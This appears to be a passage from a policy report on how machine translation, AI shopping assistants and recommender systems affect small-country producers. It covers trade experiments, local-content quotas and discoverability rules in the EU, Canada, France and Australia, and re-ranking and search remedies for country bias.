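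The best-known evidence that machine translation increases trade comes from 2014, when eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system, initially for English and Spanish. The new system translated buyers' searches, according to *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It also translated listing titles, and the proportion that three experts judged acceptable rose from 82% to 90%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

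Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (2019), compared trade before and after the change and found that the new system increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. Brynjolfsson said that making the world 26% smaller would have had the same effect on the goods they studied. The increase was 1.06% larger for each extra word in a listing's title. This supports translation as the cause, because a longer title gives a translator more to get right. An earlier version of the paper put the rise at 17.5%, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) still quotes in its *World Trade Report 2025*.

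But according to the WTO's summary, the exports that rose were American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America. The study shows that translation helped sellers in the dominant market reach customers who speak another language. It is reasonable to expect the same effect for an Estonian seller, perhaps a larger one, but that is an inference. Translation also weakens the protection that a small language gives producers at home, since an Estonian who reads no English can now shop on a foreign website.

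### Language models in an online shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, which hosts hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added a language model to one task at a time for some customers or products and kept its usual practice for the rest. The table shows the five experiments with detailed sales data. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

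| What the model did | Usual practice | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | a message saying no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | basic translation | +2.9% |
| Added product descriptions in five languages | descriptions written by people, or none | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages | messages written by staff | +1.6%* |
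| Rewrote product titles for Google advertisements | sellers' own titles | −4.5%* |

In the other two experiments, the platform's own analysts found that live translation raised customer satisfaction with support by 5.2% and that a model contesting disputed card payments won 15% more often.

The gains were largest where a seller had been offering least. The 16.3% gain is relative to offering no help at all, which is realistic for a small firm that can't staff a help desk in 20 languages. A chatbot that could pass customers on to a human had an 11.5% advantage over human agents alone, but the evidence for this was weaker. Products with fewer than 50 words of English description sold 6.5% more once the model had expanded the description, while those with longer descriptions had no measurable gain. Customers didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings after any of these changes, so the extra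 sales probably didn't come from misleading them.

In Fang and colleagues' estimates, smaller and newer sellers often gained more than large ones, but most of these differences were too imprecise to rely on. Inexperienced shoppers clearly gained more than experienced ones.

As on eBay, the experiments mostly show buyers in other languages spending more on a foreign platform. The chatbot and description tests covered only the platform's own products, which come mainly from Chinese vendors. When a Polish shopper finds the right product on the platform because its search engine now handles Polish, a shop in Poland may lose the sale. The researchers can't tell how much of the extra spending was new, because they saw sales on only one platform. They also warn that competition could cancel the gains once every firm uses the same tools. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the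 project, and a third worked there.

The effects may be much larger for products that need no shipping. *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (Sun and Trefler, 2023) estimated that using AI raised a mobile app's number of foreign users more than tenfold on average. The effect was half as large where the foreign users' government strongly restricted cross-border data flows.

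### Could an assistant find a good unknown producer?

All these tools help a firm sell to customers who have already come across it or its platform. The long-tail argument is broader. A physical shop has limited shelf space and stocks what sells best, but an online shop can list everything. If software can match each buyer with the products that suit them best, sales should spread from a few hits to the long tail, the many products that each sell a little.

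Language models strengthen the case that these systems can help small-country producers, because they can match a product to a request even if nobody has bought it yet. A runner might ask for a shoe for wide feet and icy paths, and an assistant that had read every shoemaker's website could pick out a small Swedish firm that makes one. Chu and Hou's skincare experiments suggest this could work if the assistant sees the products' specifications.

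Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) argue the opposite in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Using a mathematical model and simulations, they found that some common recommender designs reduce the variety of products sold. Collaborative filters can't suggest a product with little sales history, even one that buyers would have rated highly, and the feedback loop described earlier then widens the gap in sales.

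Fleder and Hosanagar's most surprising result is that each person can discover more while the market as a whole becomes less varied. Suppose ten listeners each play four artists that none of the others play, so 40 artists have one listener each. A recommender then suggests the same two new artists to all ten. Each listener drops one old artist and adds both new ones. Everybody now plays five artists instead of four, but the group plays 32 instead of 40, and ten artists have lost their only listener. Slee (2009), in *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche*, uses this result to answer people who say that Netflix has broadened their taste. They may be right about their own taste even if the market has become less varied.

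An assistant that reads product pages doesn't need sales records, so it avoids the problem with collaborative filters. But an assistant that answers from memory has a similar problem, because it relies on mentions in its training text instead of past sales. Even an assistant that reads widely could reduce variety by giving millions of runners the same five names. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that the outcome depends on basic design choices, so we can't tell from either argument what assistants in general will do.

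The long-tail argument holds only if the assistant looks products up, its search reaches small producers' pages, and it compares products by their details instead of their names. The evidence so far is mixed. Smaller firms got more than their share of mentions in Żatuchin's sample, but most of the online stores Recomaze scanned got no recommendations.

### Which firms and countries use the tools

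In March 2025, the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce surveyed 158 businesses about AI and trade. Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, 37% thought AI could cut their communication costs by more than half, compared with 11% of larger firms. But only 41% of the smaller firms used AI, compared with over 60% of the larger ones. Two thirds of firms in high-income economies used it, compared with less than a third in low-income ones. These percentages are rough because only about 100 small firms and 60 large ones answered.

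Surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggest that many small firms use AI in simple ways. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* found that 31% of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries used generative AI in late 2024, from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany. In a later survey of over 2,000 such firms in 12 countries, 61% used at least one AI tool, but three quarters of those were "AI novices" that used simple tools for isolated tasks, according to entnerd's *OECD Study*. The later sample isn't representative, according to the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), so the two figures don't measure growth. Novices can still get much of the benefit found in the online shop experiments, since translating a listing takes little skill.

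AI could make world trade 34% to 37% larger in 2040 than it would otherwise be, according to *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025). In the WTO's simulations, incomes in poorer economies rise by 8% if they don't catch up technologically and by 15% if they halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely. Incomes in high-income economies rise by 14%.

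These forecasts contain little information about small countries because the WTO groups economies by income, not size. Part of the projected gain also depends on what firms expect. The simulations assume that AI cuts translation-related costs by 25.5%, a figure that comes from the survey of 158 firms, according to slides from the WTO (2026). The simulations mainly model lower trade costs, higher productivity and a shift of tasks from workers to AI, and none of these accounts for which firms an assistant recommends.

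Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, separate a country's gains as a buyer from its gains as a seller. They estimate that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, and the gains from abroad tend to be larger in countries that trade more, as small ones usually do. But exporters in slow-adopting countries become less competitive as foreign rivals become more productive and world prices fall. A small country could therefore become richer overall while many of its producers do worse, even if AI assistants didn't favour any country's producers.

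### When does cheaper access outweigh a lower ranking?

Suppose a firm makes a share x of its sales abroad, better translation raises its exports by a fraction g, and lower ranking by assistants cuts its sales by a fraction L both at home and abroad. Together, these changes multiply its total sales by (1 + gx) × (1 − L), so its sales grow only if L is below gx / (1 + gx).

The table uses eBay's 10.9% for g. The last column applies the earlier sales model and assumes that people who rely on assistants buy two thirds less from the firm than other buyers do.

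| Share of sales made abroad | Loss that cancels the gain | Buyers relying on assistants at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 9.8% | 14.7% |

The Swedish shoemaker sells 40% of its shoes abroad. Better translation alone would add 1,308 pairs to its yearly sales and €52,320 to its yearly profit of €200,000. The whole gain would disappear once about 6% of buyers relied on assistants. If only 2% do so now, any firm that sells more than about an eighth of its output abroad still gains more from translation than it loses to assistants. But better translation raises sales only once, and the loss grows as more people use assistants.

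The 10.9% is probably too high for firms that already sell in good English and too low for those that have never translated anything. The calculation also ignores foreign rivals that use the same tools to enter the Swedish market. If they took 7.3% of the shoemaker's home sales, that would cancel its gain abroad, even if assistants played no part in the loss.

Cheaper access to foreign markets and lower ranking in recommendations often affect different firms. A producer with no foreign customers can only gain from being recommended abroad, and an unusual product that is easy to ship has the best chance of being recommended. A newspaper that covers one small country gains almost nothing from translation, because few foreigners want its local news, but its own readers can now read foreign newspapers in translation.

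## Do quotas and discoverability rules raise the consumption of local work?

Governments mainly use three kinds of rule to promote local work. A content quota sets a legal minimum share of local or regional works in a catalogue or schedule. A discoverability rule requires a service to make local works easy to find, not just available. An investment duty requires a service to spend part of its income on local production. There is little good evidence that these rules change what people watch or hear when they choose for themselves.

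| Rule | Minimum share | Prominence | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, on-demand video | 30% European works | required, but countries choose the method | optional for each country |
| Canada, streaming services | none | expected, with no targets yet | 15% of Canadian revenue for video services, now in doubt |
| Quebec, not yet in force | French-language share, awaiting regulations | awaiting regulations | no fixed duty |
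| France, radio | 40% French-language songs | must air when many people are listening | none |
| Australia, video streaming | none | none | 10% of programme spending or 7.5% of revenue |

### The EU's 30% rule

Since 2018, the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has required on-demand video services to keep at least 30% European works in their catalogues and to give those works prominence. Services with few viewers or little revenue are exempt. The European Commission's guidelines base the 30% share on the number of titles and treat each season of a series as one title, so a season of an expensive new drama counts the same as a 40-year-old film.

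The prominence requirement is much vaguer. The directive's preamble suggests a home-page section for European works, a way to search for them, or a minimum share of them in banners, and each country decides what is enough. In a lenient country, a service might comply by adding a row of European films that few viewers scroll down to.

The EU's 30% quota for European works does little for any one small country. "European" includes British, French and German works, so a service can meet the quota in Estonia without a single Estonian title. Each service also follows the catalogue rules of the country where it has its EU base. For Netflix that is the Netherlands, so Estonia can't set a higher quota for Netflix. But the directive lets countries require investment from foreign services that target their viewers, so Estonia could require Netflix to invest. France uses this power to require large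 streaming services to put at least 20% of their French revenue into European works, mostly French-language ones.

### Canada's two decisions

Canada's Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, extended broadcasting law to streaming services. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the federal regulator, writes the detailed rules, and it published two decisions on May 21, 2026.

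In its spending decision, the CRTC (2026) required foreign video services with at least C$25 million in yearly Canadian revenue to spend 15% of it on Canadian programmes. Canadian broadcasters of that size must spend 25%, down from between 30% and 45% for the largest groups. A foreign service with C$1 billion in Canadian revenue would have to spend C$150 million, including at least C$45 million on French-language programmes. Half of that C$45 million would have to go to new programmes made with Canadian partners who hold most of the copyright. Netflix, Apple and Roku had argued for 5% or less, citing other countries' rules, but those rules vary widely, and France requires 20%.

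The discoverability decision concerns what services show on screen. The Act requires services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026). The CRTC (2026) calls a work discoverable if it is available and visible even to people who aren't looking for it. It expects services to include Canadian works in their general playlists, carousels and recommendations as well as in a Canadian section, and to treat them fairly beside the services' own productions. Fair treatment could matter as much as nationality, given the evidence that Netflix's own series are more likely to reach its Top 10.

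But the CRTC's decision sets no targets. The CRTC found no widely accepted way to measure how visible a work is on a platform. It also found that services don't all use the legal definition of Canadian work, so a "Canadian" playlist may contain songs that don't qualify. Each service will first have to measure how often it shows Canadian works and how often people click on them, then make commitments. The CRTC expects its first review after three years of measurement and reporting. The Act lets the CRTC require a result but not a specific algorithm.

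Neither decision created an immediate obligation, according to the law firm Cassels' *A "Stream" Of New Policies* (2026). In June, the federal government told the CRTC to drop the 15% rule. The discoverability framework covers music services, but the 15% rule applies only to video, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and major music DSPs on alert as Canada triples streaming tax*. An earlier rule required large music services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue. Apple, Amazon and Spotify challenged it, and a court paused the payments until an appeal is decided.

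### Quebec, French radio and Australia

Quebec's legislature adopted a streaming law, Bill 109, in December 2025 with support from all parties. It requires services to register and to offer interfaces that users can easily set to French, and it lets the government regulate the proportion and promotion of original French-language content (Geist, 2026, *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*). By late August 2026 it was not in force, because the province still had to set up an oversight office and decide which platforms to cover. The law does not set the proportion of French-language content. In that autumn's election campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed 30% for large platforms, according to Plante (2026), *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone*.

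French radio stations have had a quota since 1996. In general, at least 40% of the songs they play at times of significant listening must be in French or a regional language, and half of those must be new releases or by new talent. Stations with certain formats can choose a different mix. Because the quota is based on language, songs by Angèle, a Belgian who sings in French, count towards it and David Guetta's English-language songs don't, which is the reverse of how the two artists are treated in the Deezer data.

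Since January 2026, Australia has required subscription video services with more than a million Australian subscribers to invest at least 10% of their programme spending for Australia, or 7.5% of their Australian revenue, in new Australian drama, documentaries and children's, arts and educational programmes. The law doesn't set a minimum share of Australian titles in the catalogue or require services to show the programmes prominently.

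### Why a bigger catalogue may change little

Suppose a video service has 6,000 titles, of which 600 are local. It could reach a 30% quota by adding about 1,700 local titles. Suppose also that 80% of viewing starts from the home page, where 10% of titles are local, and that the other 20% is spread evenly across the catalogue.

Before the quota, 10% of viewing is local. After it, local titles watched from the home page still make up 8% of all viewing, while those found by browsing make up 6% instead of 2%. The quota has tripled the local share of the catalogue but raised the local share of viewing only to 14%. If the service had instead made 30% of its home page local without adding any titles, the local share of viewing would have been 26%.

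Both results are probably too high. People who search usually have a title in mind and would seldom pick an old film that the service bought to fill a quota. They may also ignore a local title on the home page if it doesn't appeal to them. A catalogue quota can't do much when most people choose from what the ranking shows them.

A prominence rule can also fail if it makes a service show titles that people skip. An ordinary recommender will learn to show those titles less, so the service will have to keep overriding it. The CRTC's plan to count clicks as well as appearances would at least identify local titles that appear often but get few clicks, which need something other than more exposure.

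### What happened to listening and viewing?

Radio should provide the best evidence because its quotas are the oldest. Canada has had them since 1971. Under the long-standing levels, 35% of the popular music on English-language commercial stations must be Canadian, and 65% of the vocal music on French-language stations must be in French. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2025) puts the "natural level of consumption" at about 10% for Canadian music and less for French vocal music. It asked the CRTC to cut the quotas to 25% and 40%, respectively.

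If the Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB) is right, English-language stations must play about three and a half times as much Canadian music as listeners choose for themselves, even after half a century of exposure. But the CAB represents stations that want lower quotas, and its figure doesn't show what people would choose if the quota had never existed. Without decades of airplay, Canadian music might have made up 5% of what they choose instead of 10%.

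The quota also raises listening directly, because people who leave the radio on hear what it plays. Suppose Canadians spend half their listening time on radio, where 35% of the music is Canadian, and half on streaming services, where 10% of the music they choose is Canadian. Canadian music then makes up 22.5% of what they hear. If radio's share of listening time falls to a fifth, that figure drops to 15%, even with the same quota and the same tastes. A radio quota therefore loses much of its effect as listeners move to streaming, and it could speed up the move if they dislike the music it adds.

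The Digital Media Association (DIMA, 2025), which represents streaming companies, disputes that local music needs such help. It told the CRTC that Canadian music is "a story of growth, not crisis". That claim is consistent with the rise of domestic artists in European charts, but not with the fall in the number of Australian artists among Australia's most-streamed. Like the CAB, which has an interest in lowering quotas, DIMA has an interest in avoiding them.

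French evidence doesn't settle the matter either. French songs led among the biggest hits in both streams and downloads, which could be because 20 years of radio quotas helped to create hits or simply because French listeners like French hits. Domestic music was gaining in the charts of many countries in those years, so a rise in France would not by itself be evidence that its quota worked.

In video, the supply of local work seems to affect viewing more than catalogue rules do. South Korea and Japan, where local productions account for more than half of Netflix viewing time, set no catalogue quota for streaming services. Both have large production industries and languages that few foreign series use. Australia's investment duty is meant to increase supply, but a series can take years to write, finance and film, so 2026 viewing figures would be weak evidence of whether it works.

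### Who pays, and who benefits?

The most common objection is that viewers will pay. Prime Minister Mark Carney defended dropping the 15% rule by saying this was "not the time to raise the costs for Canadians", according to AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers* (2026). The rule would have taken C$3 of every C$20 in subscription revenue. Viewers would have paid less than that if a service already made programmes that qualified, or absorbed some of the cost, and they would have got Canadian programmes in return.

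A quota can reduce viewers' choice as well as cost them money. Geist, a law professor who opposes Bill 109, argues that services would meet a French-language percentage partly by cutting English-language programmes. In the earlier example, the service could reach 30% just by dropping 4,000 of its 5,400 foreign titles. Few services would go that far, since subscribers would leave, but a service in a small market might decide that cutting its catalogue is cheaper than buying 1,700 new titles.

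When a quota counts titles, the cheapest way to comply is to buy old ones in bulk, which pays local rights holders a little and gives producers almost no new work. Counting money instead of titles prevents this, and Australia goes further by counting only new programmes. French lawmakers closed a similar loophole in radio in 2016, after stations had met the quota by playing the same few songs over and over. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the excess no longer counts toward the quota.

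Another objection is that large domestic companies benefit most. Under the May decision, a Canadian broadcaster with C$1 billion in revenue would owe C$250 million instead of C$300 million to C$450 million. The CRTC expects total funding to stabilise at more than C$2 billion a year, according to Music Business Worldwide, so part of the streamers' money would replace spending that Canadian broadcasters no longer had to make. The CRTC replies that funding can't depend on broadcasters alone because audiences and revenue are moving online. It also requires the largest companies, Canadian and foreign, to spend at least 30% of their contribution on programmes whose copyright is mostly Canadian-owned. This rule protects independent producers better than a catalogue share, which a broadcaster could meet with its own older programmes.

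### What counts as local?

A quota needs a legal definition of local work, and any definition will exclude some obvious cases. On Canadian radio, a song normally has to pass two of four tests to count as Canadian: whether a Canadian wrote the music, wrote the lyrics, is the main performer, or performed or recorded the song in Canada. At a hearing transcribed in the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 26 septembre 2025* (2025), a music-streaming company cited the Calgary singer Tate McRae and the Toronto producer Boi1da as Canadian successes, and complained that neither the current definition nor the proposed one would cover all such successes.

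The company's complaint is partly fair, because pop songs often have many writers from several countries. But a looser definition would help established stars first. If every song by a famous Canadian counted, a service could meet its target with a few global hits that it would have promoted anyway, and a new band from Halifax would gain nothing. The stricter definition directs more of the benefit to people who live and work in Canada, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

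Ranking software also needs data on which works meet the definition. On October 29, 2026, the CRTC (2026) launched a free, downloadable database for identifying Canadian music, which addresses the problem of missing country labels in the Deezer data. No similar list exists yet for film and television, but the CRTC plans a working group to develop common standards. Several companies told the regulator that they receive no accurate data on which programmes have official Canadian status, so they decide for themselves what to promote as Canadian.

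### Trade retaliation

The United States had already named Canada's Online Streaming Act as a trade irritant when the CRTC announced the 15% contribution, according to AP's *Canadian regulator triples US streamers financial contributions to Canadian content* (2026). The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios and streamers, asked the Canadian cabinet to reconsider, and the US ambassador called on Ottawa to rescind the policy. On June 3, Culture Minister Marc Miller said the government had told the CRTC to back down and would give the sector C$600 million of public money instead. He said American objections were not the only reason. The chair of the Canadian Media Producers Association was concerned that Ottawa had "sold out Canadian culture".

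Unlike a levy, public funding doesn't raise subscription prices, and it is less likely to offend a trading partner. But taxpayers pay for it, and a later government can cut it. In August, dozens of cultural organisations urged Carney to keep the streamers' payments, according to The Canadian Press' *Cultural sector urges Carney not to scrap streamers' CanCon financial contributions* (2026).

The concession didn't end the dispute. Trade talks broke down in August, and Carney said American demands on discoverability would have limited Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). Geist reports that the United States denied French was a concern, but that Canada's ambassador in Washington confirmed the amount of French-language content on American services was part of the dispute.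 The CRTC said it would go ahead with its discoverability rules.

The payments are still unsettled. A court filing showed that Ottawa still planned to end them even though the talks had failed (Legree 2026, *'Nothing further to report'*). A month later, MPs from the governing Liberal party promised that large American streamers would still have to help pay for Canadian programmes, and the industry was waiting for a new policy (Legree 2026, *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*).

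The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico exempts cultural industries, but if one country uses the exemption, the others may respond with a measure "of equivalent commercial effect". That response need not be limited to culture, so a quota that earns a film producer C$1 million could lead to a tariff that costs a shoemaker the same amount. A small country that sells much of its output to one large partner would struggle to take that risk alone. EU countries are better protected because they negotiate trade as a bloc.

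Quebec's law has opponents in both Canada and the United States. Geist considers it unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal responsibility in Canada, and he expects the federal government to support a court challenge if the law takes effect.

### Could such rules reach assistants?

Broadcasting law covers little of what assistants do. Canada's Broadcasting Act excludes images that consist mainly of text from its definition of a programme, so a written list of Canadian films isn't broadcasting. The EU directive applies to services that mainly provide programmes under their own editorial responsibility, which doesn't describe ChatGPT. If a user asks an assistant for music and it opens a playlist on Spotify, the discoverability rules apply to Spotify but not to the assistant that picked the playlist. Quebec has yet to decide which platforms its law will cover, but the law concerns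 cultural content, so it wouldn't help producers of other goods, such as shoes.

A quota would also be hard to define for an assistant, which has no catalogue. If a 30% quota applied to each answer, a five-name list would need one and a half local names. A regulator could measure the share across all answers instead, but an assistant could then meet the target on questions where local names are easy to recommend, such as those about accounting software or nearby restaurants, and leave its shoe recommendations unchanged. A quota for each type of product would prevent this, but it would require the assistant to recommend local laptops even in a country that makes none.

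For ordinary goods, such a quota would probably be illegal as well. In 1982, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken Community law by backing a campaign to promote Irish products. A Swedish law that made assistants favour Swedish shoes over German ones would interfere with trade much more directly. World trade rules also generally forbid countries from treating imported goods worse than domestic ones, but they make an exception for cinema screen quotas. Governments therefore have far more freedom to protect local films than ordinary local goods.

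The EU's Digital Services Act regulates systemic risks and sets no quota for local work. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to media pluralism, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so the rules should also cover the AI Overviews on its results pages. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service.

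A Danish newspaper could argue that an assistant that rarely cites Danish outlets harms media pluralism in Denmark. A shoemaker would have a much weaker case, since the Act doesn't list local firms' lost sales as a risk. Even the newspaper would have no right to a particular share of citations, because the company that runs the assistant first judges its own risks and chooses its own remedies.

Another of the Act's duties could hurt local producers. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The simplest such version is a chart of the most popular items, and in the Last.fm simulation a chart pooled across countries cut the local share of recommendations by almost half. Platforms can avoid this with a separate chart for each country, but the Act doesn't require it.

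Australia's planned News Media Bargaining Incentive would charge large search and social media companies, and reduce the charge for those that pay Australian news publishers. Koskie, who found few Australian links in Copilot's news summaries, wants the scheme to cover AI tools too. The charge would apply whether or not a company carries news, so companies could not avoid it by removing news. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada after the country passed a law in 2023 that would have made platforms pay for news they carried, and Canadian outlets lost the readers those sites had sent them.

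Extending the Incentive to assistants would therefore give Australian publishers income without giving AI companies a reason to drop them. It could replace some of the revenue they lose when readers stop clicking. But an AI company could pay an Australian newspaper in full and go on citing American ones, unless part of the reduction also depended on where it sends readers.

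## What changes to models, data and search would reduce the bias?

Developers and streaming services don't have to wait for a law to change how their systems rank results, what the systems search and the data used to train them. They can make these changes for goods such as shoes as well as for songs. Outsiders can audit the results, and producers can make their own products easier to find. Several of these remedies mainly protect producers' sales in their home countries.

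### Re-ranking toward what people already choose

Calibration means recommending items in the same proportions that a user chooses unaided. The usual example, from a 2018 paper by Steck, is that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romances. The same method works with countries instead of genres.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on the subject. Most of the methods leave the recommender alone and re-rank its output. The recommender predicts how relevant each item is to the user, and the re-ranker takes the top candidates, often 100, and looks for the list with the highest value of:

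(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × miscalibration

Relevance is the sum of the predicted scores. Miscalibration is the distance between the list's mix of countries and the user's. It is usually calculated as the sum over countries of p × ln(p/q), where p is a country's share of the user's plays and q is its share of the list, and it is zero when the two mixes match. The service sets λ between 0, which ignores the mix, and 1, which ignores relevance.

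Suppose 40% of the music a Swede plays is Swedish, 40% American and 20% from elsewhere. The table uses invented scores to show five recommendations before and after full calibration.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | American song, 0.90 | American song, 0.90 |
| 2 | American song, 0.88 | American song, 0.88 |
| 3 | British song, 0.85 | British song, 0.85 |
| 4 | American song, 0.84 | Swedish song, 0.78 |
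| 5 | American song, 0.80 | Swedish song, 0.72 |
| Total | 4.27 | 4.13 |

The new list matches the listener's mix, but its predicted relevance is 3.3% lower. Most of that loss comes from replacing the 0.84 song with the 0.72 song, a drop of 0.12. Replacing the 0.80 song with the 0.78 song loses only 0.02. With the usual small adjustment that keeps q above zero, one Swedish song enters the list at any λ above about 0.01, but the second enters only when λ is above 0.52.

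The loss of accuracy from re-ranking can be small in practice. Vaez Barenji and Farzi (2023), in *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems*, re-ranked film and book recommendations until each continent's producers had about the same share of recommendations as they had of the data, starting with the swaps expected to reduce accuracy least. Accuracy stayed the same for books. For films it fell slightly, stayed the same or rose, depending on the recommender.

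Calibration stops a recommender from making a small share smaller, but it also preserves the imbalance in the data. North American books received 92.3% of the ratings and South American books 0.02%, so a perfectly calibrated system would give South American books one recommendation in 5,000.

There is little evidence from real services. Of the papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88% tested their methods only on past data. They found one field test, which calibrated for popularity instead of country. It promoted less popular items without reducing clicks, but such tests often last only a few weeks. Re-ranking takes extra computing for every user, and average results can look good even when some users' recommendations get worse.

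Fixing popularity bias doesn't fix the mix of countries in recommendations. In the feedback simulation by Lesota and colleagues, the ItemKNN algorithm kept listeners closest to their usual balance of hits and lesser-known songs but moved them furthest from their usual mix of countries.

Calibrating each listener's list also doesn't guarantee producers a particular share of all recommendations. In *MOReGIn*, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024) designed a re-ranker that controls both calibration and producers' shares by sorting candidates by genre and by the producer's continent. Genre and continent are connected. In their song data, for example, listeners played far more electronic and dance music from Europe than from elsewhere, so a service that recommends too little dance music will probably also recommend too few European artists.

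Calibration alone can't help listeners who have just joined or have played only international hits. A service could start them from their country's average mix. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) supports this, as using a listener's country predicted music ratings better than using one model for everybody. Training a separate recommender for each country is less dependable, since the bias still went in different directions when Matrosova and colleagues tried it.

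Calibration does little for exporters. If 2% of a German's plays are Swedish, a ten-song list must contain either no Swedish songs or at least one, which is already 10%, and the re-ranker will usually include none. A service could avoid this by calibrating across many lists, but Swedish artists would still keep only the share of German listening they already have. An assistant that used national sales figures in the same way would give the Swedish shoemaker, with 10% of its home market, about one place in ten in Sweden and almost none in Germany.

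### Searching in the right place and language

The developer of an assistant that searches the web can pass on the user's location, have the assistant search in the local language, or use a search engine that covers the country better. Passing on the location alone seems to do little. Kerche and colleagues set the location wherever a model's API allowed, and local users still got less domestic news from the models than from search engines. Perplexity's results didn't appear to depend on location.

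Searching in the local language should help more, judging by the accounting-software test, but many countries share a language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, professional and licensing exams, and on English translations of them. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with questions about Panama and Uruguay. Assistants therefore also need to use location when serving a small country that shares a language with larger neighbours.

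Reading foreign-language pages can also make answers worse. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' accuracy on questions about recent news fell from 61.6% to 57.6% when the researchers didn't translate the source documents into English. An assistant could translate the pages first, though this adds a step.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash about everyday life in ten countries, with and without Google search. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model picked Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly picked "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Search raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. The overall gain was statistically significant, though Kerche and colleagues describe it as small.

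In another test, search also made the model considerably more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. The researchers described the person with a single trait, such as "a fighter", so the right answer was that the model couldn't know. A similar bias might lead an assistant to suggest Swiss firms for watches but never for software, though the experiment didn't test products.

Search didn't improve longer answers either. People from the ten countries rated stories that the model had set there, and found those written with search no more culturally aware than those written without it. All the questions and stories were in English, so local-language searches might give different results.

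A specially built database can't easily replace the web. The researchers combined four collections of cultural facts, but the resulting database helped less consistently than search and contained no mention of the Ethiopian Coffee club. About a fifth of the entries in one collection and a quarter in another were about the United States.

The sources a search engine returns matter as much as whether the assistant searches. GPT-4.1's excess optimism about Chinese firms disappeared when it was given Chinese news, but not when it ran its own searches, and the share of news about Peru that came from Peruvian sources depended heavily on the search engine. For some countries, a developer might therefore reduce the bias more by switching search engines than by changing the model, if licences and prices allow it.

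These changes mainly help producers sell at home. A German runner's assistant would search in German and find German reviews of shoes sold in Germany. To help the Swedish shoemaker in Germany, it would also have to search in Swedish, and searching in every exporter's language would make each answer slower and more expensive. A search company could do this more cheaply by translating product reviews once, so that a German query could find a Swedish review.

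### Local training data and national models

Training a model on more local text should make it more likely to have information about local firms and to name them. Developers can include this text when they train a large multilingual model, continue training an existing model on it, or build a national or regional model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, Singapore's SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages or the Chilean-led Latam-GPT.

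A public model doesn't gain good local knowledge just by being multilingual. The table shows the percentage of INCLUDE-2.0 questions that some of the models got right, averaged over all the languages. Guessing would score 25%. The last column covers questions asked in the local language about facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures.

| Model | All questions, local language | All questions, English | Facts from local sources |
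|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 45.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 38.5 | 43.9 | 32.2 |

Apertus scored about half as high as Gemini, and not much better than guessing on facts from local sources. Romanou and at least one of her colleagues also worked on Apertus, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. The multiple-choice format may have lowered its score, because models had to reply with a letter and weaker ones don't always follow such instructions. The averages also cover dozens of countries, so they don't measure what Apertus knows about Switzerland.

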